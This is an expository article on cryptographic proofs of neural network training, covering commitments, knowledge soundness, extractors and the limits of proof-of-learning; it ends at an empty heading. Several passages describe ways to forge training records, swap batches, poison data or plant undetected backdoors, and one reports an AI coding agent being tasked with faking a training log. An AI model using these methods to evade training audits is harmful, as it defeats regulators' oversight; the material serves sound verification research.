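# Knowledge soundness and witness extraction in proofs of neural network training

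## What a proof of training claims, and the terms it needs

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a machine learning model came from running a particular training algorithm on a particular dataset. Training a neural network starts with random numbers, called weights, and adjusts them step by step until the network does well on the examples in the dataset. Nobody can tell how the finished weights were produced just by reading them. A developer could convince a customer or regulator of a model's origin by handing over the data and letting them repeat the training, but the data is often confidential, the weights are worth money, and repeating the training takes as much computation as the original run. With a proof of training, the developer keeps the data and weights secret and supplies evidence that the other side can check. If the evidence reveals nothing beyond the truth of the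 claim, it is called a zero-knowledge proof of training, or zkPoT.

A lender scores loan applications with a neural network. A regulator wants to be sure that the lender trained the network on its own repayment records, using a procedure the regulator has approved, and not on a purchased file that lists applicants' ethnicity. The lender will not reveal the records or the weights. Instead, it publishes two short strings, c_D and c_w, which are commitments to the dataset and to the weights. It claims that the approved algorithm, run on the dataset committed to in c_D, outputs the weights committed to in c_w.

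*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifiable training from verifiable testing, which certifies a reported accuracy figure, and from verifiable inference, which certifies that a given prediction came from the committed model. An applicant who suspects the lender used a different model to reject her needs a proof of inference, because a proof of training doesn't show which model made the decision.

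### The claim as a relation

Cryptographers write such a claim as a relation, that is, a set of pairs. One half of each pair is the *statement*, which everybody sees. The other half is the *witness*, the secret that makes the statement true. For the lender the relation is

R = { ((c_D, c_w, Train), (D, s, w, r_D, r_w)) : c_D = Com(D; r_D), c_w = Com(w; r_w), Train(D, s) = w }

Train is the algorithm with all its settings, D is the dataset, and w is the weights. The seed s is the number from which the algorithm derives its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The strings r_D and r_w are the randomness used in the commitments to D and w. A pair belongs to R when both commitments open correctly and the training equation holds. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives the same relation for XGBoost, which builds collections of decision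 trees, but without a seed, because its training algorithm takes only the data as input.

The seed appears only in the secret half, so the equation holds as long as *some* seed works. A regulator who worries that the lender tried ten thousand seeds and kept the most convenient result would have to put the seed, or a commitment to it, in the public half.

The training equation is also an exact equality, so the relation is well defined only if Train is an exactly specified computation. Ordinary training does not quite meet this requirement. Melissaris and colleagues point out that floating-point results vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding mode, so there is no unique run to check against. They rewrote XGBoost in fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as whole numbers on an agreed scale, and its accuracy stayed within 1% of the standard version on real datasets.

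A statement is true if it has at least one witness. The set of true statements, L = { x : there is a y with (x, y) in R }, is the *language* of the relation.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short string that fixes a message without revealing it. The lender picks a random string r, computes c = Com(m; r) from the message m, and publishes c. To open the commitment later, the lender reveals m and r, and anyone can check them by recomputing c.

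The commitment is *hiding* if c reveals nothing about m. In the formal definition, an adversary names two messages of equal length and receives a commitment to one of them, chosen by a coin toss. No efficient adversary can guess which one with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. A probability is negligible if, as the security parameter n (roughly, the key length) grows, it eventually falls below 1/n^k for every constant k.

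The commitment is *binding* if the lender cannot later open it to a different message. Formally, no efficient algorithm outputs two different messages m and m', with random strings r and r', such that Com(m; r) = Com(m'; r'), except with negligible probability. Many datasets must share the same 32-byte commitment, because there are far more possible datasets of many gigabytes than 32-byte strings. Binding means only that it is infeasible to find two such datasets.

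### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, replaced the written proof with an exchange of messages between two machines, a prover and a verifier. They compared an ordinary proof to one "written down in a book" and theirs to one "explained in class", where the listener may interrupt with questions. The verifier's questions are random, and its confidence in the proof depends on the prover being unable to predict them. The verifier therefore has to trust its own coin tosses but not the prover.

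*Completeness* means that, for every pair (x, y) in R, an honest prover (one that holds y and follows the protocol) makes the verifier accept x with probability 1 or negligibly less than 1.

*Soundness* means that no prover can make the verifier accept a false statement, that is, an x outside L, with more than negligible probability. Goldwasser and colleagues required this to hold even against provers with unlimited computing power. Proofs about short commitments to large datasets can't meet that requirement, because an unlimited prover could find different datasets with the same commitment c_D and open it to whichever one it preferred. Soundness for these proofs therefore covers only efficient provers, and many cryptographers call such a protocol an *argument*.

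*Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, for every efficient verifier, honest or not, there is an efficient *simulator* that receives only the statement and produces conversations that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. Knowledge here means the result of a computation that the recipient could not have done alone. A thousand random bits carry information but no knowledge, since the recipient could have generated them by tossing coins. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a crime reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer. If the reporter can make up conversations just like those he would have with the officer, he gains no knowledge by calling.

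Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1988), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, tightened the condition to account for information the verifier already has. A regulator, for example, may already hold some of the lender's records or the transcripts of last year's proofs. The simulation must now succeed whatever prior information the verifier has, even if the test that tries to tell simulated conversations from real ones uses that information too.

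### What it means for a machine to know something

Soundness only stops a dishonest lender from proving a false statement. If the statement is true, soundness doesn't guarantee that the lender knows a witness for it. *Knowledge soundness* adds this guarantee by requiring that an efficient algorithm, the *extractor*, can recover a valid witness from any prover that gets a statement accepted. Anyone who can make the regulator accept could therefore also produce D, s, w and the commitment randomness.

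Feige and colleagues based their definition on a parenthetical remark by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff that a machine knows S if some efficient second machine, with complete control over the first, can print S. One of their examples shows why this is reasonable. Alice claims to know the two prime factors of a number N. Bob sends her random numbers, and she returns a square root modulo N for about a quarter of them. Bob cannot factor N with these answers, but he could have done so with high probability if he had squared numbers of his own choosing and sent her the squares. Since Alice cannot tell which he did, Bob should believe that she knows the factors.

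Knowledge in this sense is a broad notion, as Feige and colleagues admitted. The secret may be in a part of the program that the program never reads, or it may be recoverable only by combining the results of many runs. The prover need not be "aware" of it. This hardly matters for the lender, since the regulator cares whether the dataset can be extracted from the lender's machinery, not whether anyone at the firm has looked at it.

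### An extractor at work

The standard example is Claus Schnorr's proof that one knows a discrete logarithm. A small version uses powers of g = 2 modulo 23. Since 2^11 = 2048 = 89 · 23 + 1, the powers repeat every eleven steps, so exponents count modulo 11. The prover's secret is a = 7, and the public value is h = 2^7 = 128 ≡ 13 (mod 23). Anyone can recover 7 from 13 here by trial and error, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the exponent on an ordinary computer in well-chosen groups of cryptographic size.

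The prover picks a fresh random exponent k and sends t = g^k. The verifier replies with a random challenge e between 0 and 10. The prover answers with z = k + e·a modulo 11, and the verifier accepts if g^z = t · h^e.

Let k = 5, so that t = 32, or 9 modulo 23. For the challenge e = 3, the prover answers z = 5 + 21 = 26, or 4 modulo 11. The verifier computes 2^4 = 16 and 9 · 13^3 ≡ 9 · 12 = 108 ≡ 16 (mod 23), and accepts because the two values match.

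Now let the extractor put the prover back to the moment just after it sent t = 9, and try the challenge e' = 8. The answer is z' = 5 + 56 = 61, or 6 modulo 11, and it passes the check as well. The random k is the same in both answers, so subtraction removes it:

a = (z' − z) / (e' − e) = (6 − 4) / (8 − 3) = 2/5

Dividing by 5 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 5 · 9 = 45 ≡ 1 (mod 11), so the secret is 2 · 9 = 18 ≡ 7 (mod 11). Dividing one verification equation by the other gives g^(z' − z) = h^(e' − e) for any two accepted answers to different challenges after the same t, even if the prover never computed k + e·a.

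Cryptographers call this property *special soundness*. Proving that it implies knowledge soundness requires a further argument about how long the extractor must search for the second answer. *Knowledge Soundness of Compressed Σ-Protocols* shows that the implication is also tight for proofs with many rounds.

A single accepted conversation would not have been enough, because someone who does not know 7 can produce one by working backwards. They can pick e = 3 and z = 9, then solve for t = 2^9 / 13^3, which is 12 modulo 23. The conversation (12, 3, 9) passes the check, since 2^9 and 12 · 12 both leave 6. The simulator produces conversations for an honest verifier in the same way, without knowing 7, so real ones reveal nothing about it. A cheating prover can also use this method, and it works when they guess the challenge in advance, which happens one time in eleven.

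The extractor's success doesn't help the regulator either, because the calculation requires two answers to the same first message. A real verifier gets only one. If it asks for another round, the prover draws a new k, so the subtraction leaves two unknowns, the secret and the difference between the two values of k, instead of the secret alone. The extractor is an algorithm inside a security proof and can reset its copy of the prover at will, while the verifier can only exchange messages with a machine on someone else's premises. If the prover used the same k twice, or ran on a computer that the verifier could restore to an earlier state, the verifier could compute the secret by the same arithmetic.

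### How long extraction may take

Suppose a dishonest prover always sends the same first message and can answer a fraction p of the q possible challenges. The extractor needs 1/p runs on average to find one accepted answer. Of the remaining q − 1 challenges, pq − 1 have answers, so the second takes (q − 1)/(pq − 1) further runs on average, slightly fewer than 1/(p − 1/q). A prover that can answer three challenges in eleven gives up the secret after about 3.7 runs and then 5 more. For a prover that can answer only one in eleven the search never ends, and rightly so, because that prover may simply have guessed. (If the first message varies, the extractor must also know when to abandon an unpromising one, which complicates the bookkeeping.)

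Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, gave the general definition the same shape. Let p(x) be the probability that a prover gets the statement x accepted. A proof system is a proof of knowledge with *knowledge error* κ if a single extractor exists that works for every prover and every true statement x with p(x) > κ(x), and outputs a witness within an expected number of steps of at most

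|x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x))

where |x| is the length of the statement and c a constant. The knowledge error is the probability with which a prover might succeed without knowing anything. In the toy example it is 1/11; in a group of realistic size it is around 1/2^256. Repetition drives it down: Bellare and Goldreich proved that m runs in sequence bring an error of κ to essentially κ^m, so that a protocol a cheat survives half the time has, after twenty runs, an error of about one in a million.

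The extractor treats the prover as a black box. It may query the prover at any point of any conversation, but it has no access to the prover's private inputs or coin tosses. Each query counts as one step, however long the prover takes to answer. If a dishonest lender's proof takes ten hours to compute and succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the extractor needs a thousand hours on average to get one accepted conversation. This is tolerable in a security proof because nobody has to run the extractor. An equivalent definition fixes the time bound and lets the success rate vary. It requires the extractor to run in expected polynomial time and output a witness with probability at least p(x) − κ(x).

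Tying the extractor's running time to the prover's success probability fixed a gap in earlier definitions. Feige and colleagues, and independently Tompa and Woll in 1987, had required extraction only from provers that succeed with non-negligible probability, meaning above 1/n^c for some fixed c and all large n. Some provers fail this condition even though their success probability is not negligible, meaning below 1/n^c for every c and all large n. Bellare and Goldreich gave an example in which the prover claims to know satisfying assignments for a sequence of logical formulas. It succeeds on a formula of length n with probability 1/n^k, where k is the number of terms in the formula's longest clause. If every value of k occurs infinitely often in the sequence, the success probability is not negligible, but no fixed c keeps it above 1/n^c for all large n, so the earlier definitions did not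 require extraction from this prover.

The gap caused problems wherever a proof of knowledge was used inside a larger protocol. Suppose Alice will send Bob the solution to a puzzle once he has convinced her that he already has it. To show that her message gives nothing away, we simulate it by extracting the solution from Bob. If Bob is a prover of the in-between kind, the old definitions did not guarantee an extractor that could do this for the whole sequence of puzzles. Bellare and Goldreich added that the 1988 definition was good enough for the identification schemes it was written for.

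Under the 1992 definition, a machine knows a witness to the extent that one can compute the witness efficiently by querying the machine. The less often the machine convinces the verifier, the longer the querying may take. This definition covers any machine, even one with unlimited computing power. Training proofs need the version restricted to efficient provers, which Bellare and Goldreich also sketched. Later papers refined the definition, but its core is still in use. *More on Proofs of Knowledge* (Halevi and Micali, 1998) added the condition that an honest prover should take about as much time to give the proof as an extraction would take. *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* (Goldreich) gave a stricter definition that avoids expected running times altogether.

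### A statement that is almost always true

The 1992 definition covers true statements only. Bellare and Goldreich treated soundness as a separate property, to be added where an application needs it, and gave remote login as a case that does not. When Alice registers, she deposits a number that has a square root by construction. Later the computer only has to find out whether the person at the other end knows the root, and false statements never arise. (Later authors usually let the bound run over all statements. A false statement has no witness, so no prover can then get it accepted with probability above κ, and soundness comes for free.)

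Every whole number has a factorisation, and every non-zero number modulo a suitable prime has a discrete logarithm. Feige and colleagues called proofs that a witness exists "meaningless" in such cases, and wrote that under the original definition of an interactive proof the verifier should always accept.

The training relation is a case of this kind, and the commitments alone can make it one. A common scheme, due to Torben Pedersen, commits to a number m as g^m · h^r. In the toy group, with g = 2 and h = 13, the commitment 18 opens to the message 4 with r = 5 and also to the message 9 with r = 9. With a suitable r, it opens to any other message too. The lender is bound only because anyone who finds two openings can compute the discrete logarithm of h from them, by subtracting the messages, subtracting the values of r, and dividing, as in Schnorr's proof. A version with one base for each entry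 commits to a whole dataset in a single group element and behaves in the same way.

The lender can publish any two group elements as c_D and c_w, and a witness will exist. For any dataset D and seed s, with w = Train(D, s), some r_D opens c_D to D and some r_w opens c_w to w. This is true even if the lender never trained anything, so there are no false statements for soundness to exclude, and the regulator can't conclude from soundness alone that any training took place. If each commitment could open to only one value, some statements would be false, but the commitments would have to be as long as the data. The lender could also still choose the dataset after the weights, since many datasets can lead to the same weights.

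## Forged training records, and which weights some dataset can produce

The fact that many datasets can lead to the same weights first caused problems in proving who owns a neural network. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to settle ownership after a network is stolen. Developers would keep a record of the training run, which a thief with only the final weights would not have. A firm that outsources training to computers it doesn't control could use the same kind of record to check the work. The scheme hides nothing from the verifier, who sees the weights and the data and repeats parts of the training.

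### The record and its spot checks

Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the computer takes a small batch of examples and works out the gradient, the direction in which the average error on the batch (the loss) grows fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (average gradient over the batch, at w_t)

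The number η is the learning rate. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset, and a run may take many epochs.

The record contains a checkpoint of the weights every k steps, a list of the examples in each batch, hashes (short fingerprints) of those examples, and the algorithm's settings. The developer encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it, and can have it timestamped.

The verifier first runs a statistical test to check whether the starting weights in each layer look like draws from the stated random distribution. If the run started from an earlier model, that model needs its own training record. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen network for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were drawn at random. Next, the verifier measures the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, picks the Q largest jumps in each epoch, and repeats the k training steps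 that produced each one. It accepts if every result lies within a distance δ of the recorded checkpoint. The tolerance is necessary because graphics processors (GPUs) don't give exactly the same results each time.

Spot checks save computation but do little to keep the training data confidential. Suppose the verifier repeats a tenth of the steps in each of 20 epochs, and the order of the examples changes each epoch. An example escapes inspection with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the verifier sees about 88% of the data.

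Jia and colleagues knew that many training paths can lead from the same initial weights to the same final weights, but they claimed that a thief who works backwards from the final weights to a plausible path needs at least as much computation as honest training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) identified the underlying assumption that a final model has only one training record, or that constructing a different one is at least as hard as the training was. Even if this assumption holds against thieves, it is of little use to a regulator facing a lender who trained the model itself, because the lender already has the whole record and needs to change only the parts it wants to hide.

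### Another batch, the same update

Gradient descent averages the gradients in a batch, and different batches can have the same average. For example, a model might have a single weight w, predict that every borrower will repay w, and have the loss (w − y)²/2 when a borrower repays y. The average gradient is w − 3 for two borrowers who repay 2 and 4, and also for two who both repay 3. Both batches move the weight by the same amount, whatever its current value, so the lender can swap one pair for the other throughout the record without changing any checkpoint.

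*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses "forging" to mean keeping a training log's checkpoints while replacing its batches with batches from another dataset. Write g(w, x) for the weights that one training step produces from weights w and batch x. A log of checkpoints w_i and batches x_i is valid with tolerance ε if the distance between w_{i+1} and g(w_i, x_i) is at most ε at every step. A forging map from dataset D to dataset D' forges every log on D that is valid with tolerance 0, using batches from D', so that each resulting log is valid with tolerance ε. If such maps exist in both directions with ε = 0, the weights that training on D can produce are exactly those that training on D' can produce.

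Thudi and colleagues were concerned with the right to be forgotten. A user might ask a firm to remove her data from a model, which the firm is supposed to do by retraining without it. The firm could instead alter its training log, substituting other examples in every batch that contained hers, and hand over the altered log. The same weights are then consistent with training on her data and with training without it, so inspecting them can't show whether her data was used. Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning is meaningful only as a property of the procedure the firm carried out, and they suggested verifiable computation as a way to check that procedure. They also proved that if two datasets come from the same source, the probability that a batch from one can replace a batch from the other, to within any fixed error ε > 0, approaches 1 as the batches grow. They did not present this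 as an attack on proof-of-learning, where the adversary is a thief who doesn't have the log.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), by Kong and colleagues, applied forging to membership inference, which tests statistically whether a model's training data included a particular record. A firm accused of using a record because of such a test could respond with a valid training log that does not contain it.

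Zhang and colleagues forged proofs of learning by making up a series of closely spaced checkpoints ending at the stolen weights. They supplied altered public images whose gradients were almost zero, so that each recomputed step stayed within the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by Fang and colleagues, reported that this attack fails when the verifier compares checkpoints at short intervals. They described a simpler attack, in which the claimed learning rate is so small that the weights barely move, whatever the data. Both attacks require the forger to know the tolerance in advance, and Suliman and colleagues add that a tiny learning rate might look suspicious. Fang and colleagues also found that a forger would be unlikely to steer a fresh run to the stolen weights by reordering genuine data.

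A cryptographic proof of the relation Train(D, s) = w proves an exact equality, so it leaves no tolerance that an attacker could exploit with made-up checkpoints. But the exchange of borrowers still works, because it changes nothing in the equation.

### How close the forgeries come

Forging real neural networks is harder than forging a one-weight model. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) argued that a verifier should accept no discrepancy, because the arithmetic is deterministic when the seeds, software and hardware are the same, so any difference is a sign of cheating. They proved that the known methods could not exactly forge the runs they considered.

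Suliman and colleagues thought this too strict for a verifier who doesn't have the original hardware, and measured how large an honest discrepancy is. They trained four networks, from one with 1,601 weights on census data to one with 5.7 million on small photographs, and recomputed each step ten times. Then they ran the published forging methods on the same logs. The comparison depends on the number format, since 16-bit formats save time but round more coarsely. (Bfloat16 keeps fewer digits than float16.)

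| Number format | Largest honest discrepancy | Error when forging a whole batch | Error when forging one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | up to about 10^-6 | at least 10,000 times larger | about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| float16 | 4 × 10^-6 to 7 × 10^-5 | at least 10,000 times larger | similarly variable |
| bfloat16 | 7 × 10^-5 to 6 × 10^-4 | about 100 times larger | equal, or about 10 times larger |

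A forger can replace a single example most easily when the network already predicts it well, because its gradient is then small and any other well-predicted example can take its place. But the example appears in every epoch, including the early ones, when its gradient is large, and the forger has to find a replacement that works each time.

A verifier who knows the honest error can therefore catch these forgeries, but that error is hard to know. On one small image network, recomputation on the same GPU gave errors of about 10^-8. With the GPU's deterministic mode on, the error was zero on the same machine but about 10^-6 between two different GPU models. A verifier who sets the threshold at 10^-8 would reject an honest developer who used the other GPU model, while a higher threshold would make forgery easier.

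The published methods only look for replacements among the remaining training data. Suliman and colleagues also asked whether an exact forgery exists anywhere. With one example per batch and one-hot labels (a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest), they proved that a fully connected network never gives two different examples the same gradient. With larger batches the answer changes. If d is the number of input values, b the batch size and d_1 the width of the first hidden layer, infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same gradient whenever

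d · b > d_1 · (d + b)

For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, a batch of 32 and 8 hidden units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so the condition holds. With 100 hidden units, it fails at this batch size and first holds at a batch size of 115. However, the alterations can be any real numbers, while pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. For one-layer networks, they built forged batches with errors near 10^-7, about 100,000 times smaller than those of earlier methods, but the pixel values and labels were invalid. They conjecture that finding a valid batch is computationally infeasible.

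Even if the conjecture is right, it concerns only how hard it is to find a forgery. Soundness depends only on whether the statement is true, and a batch that exists can make it true even if nobody can find that batch. Rounding also helps the forger because, as Thudi and colleagues observed, sufficiently similar weights become identical once a computer stores them with finitely many digits.

### Ownership contests, and seeds tied to the data

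The attacks on proof-of-learning prompted two lines of repair. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, continued to focus on verifying ownership. Schemes that repeat the training had already been broken. Chang and colleagues slightly modified a known attack to break another scheme, which examined only statistics of the checkpoints. They then sorted the remaining attacks into those that manipulate the training algorithm and those that fabricate data, and looked for a feature that distinguishes honest records from both.

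They argue that when a forger manipulates the algorithm, the data and the checkpoints have lower mutual information than in an honest run, meaning that each reveals less about the other. Nobody can measure this directly for millions of weights, so the verifier constructs synthetic data that would produce the claimed checkpoints, trains new networks on it, and tests them on a few genuine examples. The claimant whose record gives the most accurate networks wins. This method resisted the attacks that had defeated earlier schemes, and it does not require the developer to disclose training data. But it works by comparing rival claimants, and the regulator has only one lender, which did train the model, perhaps on the purchased file.

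*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data", a protocol a regulator could use to check a developer's report of what a model was trained on. With high probability, the protocol must accept an honest report and reject any report of a different dataset that a computationally feasible adversary can produce, even one who uses more resources for the forgery than for the original training. The verifier must be able to detect made-up checkpoints, and the developer must be unable to find another dataset whose honest training would give the same weights. The second condition requires restrictions on training, since otherwise a developer could declare the final weights to be the starting weights.

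Their restriction is to compute the seed from the data:

s = H( H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand )

H is a cryptographic hash function, ∘ joins strings, d_1 to d_a are the examples, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the developer may choose in order to run several experiments. If the lender swaps one pair of borrowers for another, the seed changes, so the run starts from different weights and processes the data in a different order. A forger can no longer tailor an example to the weights it will update, because those weights depend on the example. Choi and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the remaining search is extremely hard, and they treat the hash as a perfectly random function.

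They found a test for made-up checkpoints based on how networks memorise. Just after a network has trained on an example, its loss on that example is unusually low compared with its loss on held-out data, and the effect then fades. The verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this pattern for the data that supposedly preceded it. They tried the test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, over 18,000 steps and about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and on published checkpoints of the Pythia language models with up to a billion weights. With 1% of the data, the new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The tests detected records joined from two runs, checkpoints interpolated between real ones, and segments in which the developer had skipped some of the declared data.

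Undeclared data is harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for examples it has never seen. Rerunning a suspicious segment of training revealed that 5% computer code had been added to ordinary web text. But a modest addition within a few segments would go undetected, as would a small change to the weights that plants a backdoor. Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristics, and their verifier, like that of Jia and colleagues, needs access to the full training record.

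### Weights that some dataset produces

In all these disputes the weights came from a real run, and the question was whether other data could account for them. The soundness of a proof of training depends on the wider question of which lists of numbers of the right length are reachable, whether they came from training, theft or a random number generator. A list is reachable if there is a dataset and a seed from which the stated algorithm would have produced it.

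In linear regression, every list of weights has a dataset that produces it. The model predicts Xw, where each row of the table X describes one example, and training finds the w that minimises the squared distance between Xw and the labels y. For any target w*, we can take any X of full column rank (no column is a linear combination of the others) and set y = Xw*. The loss is then ‖X(w − w*)‖², which is zero at w* and positive everywhere else, so an algorithm that minimises this loss returns w*. Someone who has copied another firm's linear model can therefore construct a dataset that produces it with one matrix-vector multiplication.

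Gradient descent doesn't need to reach the minimum for this to work. Let the loss on an example be (w·x − y)²/2, with gradient (w·x − y)x. Start at w = (0, 0) with learning rate 0.1, and train on the single example x = (0.6, 0.8) with label y = 50. The prediction is 0, so the gradient is −50 · (0.6, 0.8) = (−30, −40), and the step leads to

(0, 0) − 0.1 · (−30, −40) = (3, 4)

The same construction works for every target. The input points from the starting weights to the target, and the label sets how far the weights move. If the algorithm requires a million steps, the remaining examples can be ones that (3, 4) already predicts perfectly, so their gradients are zero and the weights don't change.

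A label of 50 would look odd if honest labels ran from −1 to 1, and the algorithm could refuse it. Suppose it admits only labels in that range and inputs of length at most 1. Write a for the prediction w·x. One step changes the squared length of w by

0.2 · (y − a) · a + 0.01 · (y − a)² · ‖x‖²

which is never more than 1/19. The target (3, 4) has squared length 25, so it takes at least 475 steps. About 500 are enough, using inputs along the direction of the target that shrink as the weights grow, with the last one adjusted to land exactly. Bounding the labels has made the false history five hundred times longer and no less possible. A regulator who also limits the run to 400 steps puts (3, 4) out of reach.

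### Limits in deep networks

No general theorem establishes that every setting of a deep network's weights can be reached by training on some dataset, and for many training procedures this is plainly untrue. The nearest results come from research on data poisoning, where an attacker adds examples to someone else's dataset to push the model towards a chosen target. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya and colleagues (2021) studied convex losses, which have no false minima where training could get stuck. They showed that the distance to an *attainable* target shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of added examples. Their result therefore assumes that some dataset can produce the target. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) found that some targets can be reached only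 once the poisoned share of the data passes a threshold. A dishonest lender controls the entire dataset, so this threshold need not be an obstacle. Their method for neural networks looks for data that makes the gradient zero at the target. Training that started at the target would stay there, but a run from random weights is not guaranteed to reach it.

The arithmetic of training limits which weights a run can produce. In a dense layer, where every input feeds every output, each example contributes a gradient of rank one, meaning a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row. A plain gradient step on a batch of b examples therefore changes the layer by a matrix of rank at most b. With batches of 32, a full-rank change to a 1,000 × 1,000 layer takes at least 32 such steps. This is a weak restriction for ordinary runs and weaker still for language models, because each token in a batch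 makes its own contribution.

The distance the weights must travel is a more serious obstacle. Developers often clip gradients, which means shortening any that exceed a set length. If that length is 1 and the learning rate is 0.0003, then 100,000 plain gradient steps move the weights by at most 100,000 × 0.0003 = 30. In a network with 10 million weights, changing each one by 0.01 moves them a distance of 0.01 × √10,000,000, or about 32. Two sets of random starting weights, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02, are about 89 apart, so no dataset could lead from one to the other in that many steps. The limit depends on the optimiser. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight separately and could move every weight by roughly 30 over the same run.

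When a classifier outputs probabilities, they sum to 1, and so does a one-hot label, so the errors over all classes sum to zero. (Suliman and colleagues use this fact to construct their forgeries.) Plain gradient steps therefore never change the sum, over the classes, of the final-layer weights attached to a given feature. Apart from rounding, that sum keeps the value the seed gave it. Most lists of weights violate this condition for all 2^32 seeds that a 32-bit number allows, so plain gradient steps cannot produce them. This helps the regulator almost not at all, because adding the same amount to a feature's weight in every class leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. A lender with a purchased classifier can therefore shift its final layer until the sums match those from a seed.

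A further condition for every weight setting to be reachable is that there are at least as many combinations of dataset and seed as weight settings. Ten million 16-bit weights occupy 20 MB and can take 2^160,000,000 different values. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, occupy about 150 MB, so there are about 2^1,200,000,000 possible datasets of that size. There are therefore vastly more datasets than weight settings, but some settings may still be unreachable. For example, if the learning rate is zero, training on any dataset leaves the starting weights unchanged.

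The count is different when a developer adapts a large public model with a small dataset. Seven billion 16-bit weights occupy 14 GB, so datasets of 50 MB can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible weight settings. A setting picked at random almost certainly cannot be produced by any dataset of that size.

The one-step example relied on choosing real numbers freely, but a language model trains on tokens from a fixed list, about 50,000 of them for GPT-2. Each step therefore allows only finitely many updates, and it would be a coincidence if one of them reached a prescribed target exactly. However, the 8.8 billion tokens in the run of Choi and colleagues take about 17 GB to specify, while GPT-2's weights at 16 bits take only 248 MB, so there are far more possible datasets than settings of the weights. Counting alone therefore doesn't rule out that every setting of the weights can be produced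 by some text, but nobody knows whether it can.

Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the data, but this doesn't change these totals. There are still about 2^1,200,000,000 possible image sets, each with its own starting point and order, and 2^160,000,000 possible weight settings. If the outcomes were spread evenly, more than 2^1,000,000,000 datasets would produce each setting. They are certainly not spread evenly, but the comparison shows that the hash can stop a forger from finding a second dataset without guaranteeing that none exists.

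### A free choice of training program

So far the regulator has chosen the training algorithm. A lender that considers its algorithm a trade secret might prefer to commit to a program and reveal only that the program turned the committed data into the committed weights. This claim can also be empty, because the lender could commit to a program that ignores its input and prints w*. Every dataset then "produces" w*, by a computation that anyone can verify.

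Such a program has to contain the weights w*, so if they have no short description, the program can't be short either, and a limit on its length rules it out. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) impose such a limit by requiring the function f that carries out one training step to satisfy K(f) ≤ B, where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes f. No algorithm can calculate K in general, so in practice their system measures the size of the compiled code for the step. That code has to include any constants it uses, so hiding a dataset inside it makes it conspicuously large.

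The limit forces information to enter through the data, but the program need not learn from the data in any ordinary sense. A program of a few lines can copy the dataset's bytes into the weights, which makes every w reachable. Somebody therefore has to read the program, or choose it from an approved list, as Jia and colleagues required for any algorithm without a record of its own. *Training Witnesses* allows the program to stay hidden. If the data is public, the verifier could at least notice that it consists of encoded weights. If the program and the data are both secret, the claim remains empty even with a bound on length.

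The rest of the system is a faster version of the spot-checked record. A program running alongside the trainer records every step on a signed chain that cannot be altered without detection. Each entry contains a hash of the batch, a hash of the optimiser's internal state, and a sketch of the weights before and after the step. To make the sketch, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the result. If this reduces a row of 1,000 weights to 10 numbers, any change to the row that leaves those 10 numbers the same must alter at least 11 weights. After recording each step, the program repeats it with 1% probability and compares the sketch, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. A verifier can use further hashes of short stretches of text to check whether a given passage was in the training data.

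The strength of the proven guarantee depends on the kind of cheating. The replay catches an undeclared step that disturbs the optimiser state whenever that step is selected, so one such step escapes detection with probability 0.99, and 459 all escape with probability just under 1%. The guarantee is far weaker for a cheat that leaves the optimiser state intact and changes only weights invisible to the sketch. With 11 altered weights out of 100 million, the guaranteed chance of detection is about one in a billion per step. The sketch did better in experiments. On a model with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma used an optimiser with access to the sketch to search for changes the sketch would miss, and it still detected every change that affected the output appreciably.

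All of this depends on trusting the program that writes the chain, which runs on the trainer's own machine. The practical version protects the program by obfuscation. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate it, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. They report that an AI coding agent failed to produce a false record in eight hours, but they do not claim to have done a full security audit. The version they use for their proofs replaces obfuscation with a cryptographic proof of execution. The verifier must also hold the complete starting state and trust that nobody has hidden anything in it. The system adds little overhead. For a language model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

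### What remains for soundness to exclude

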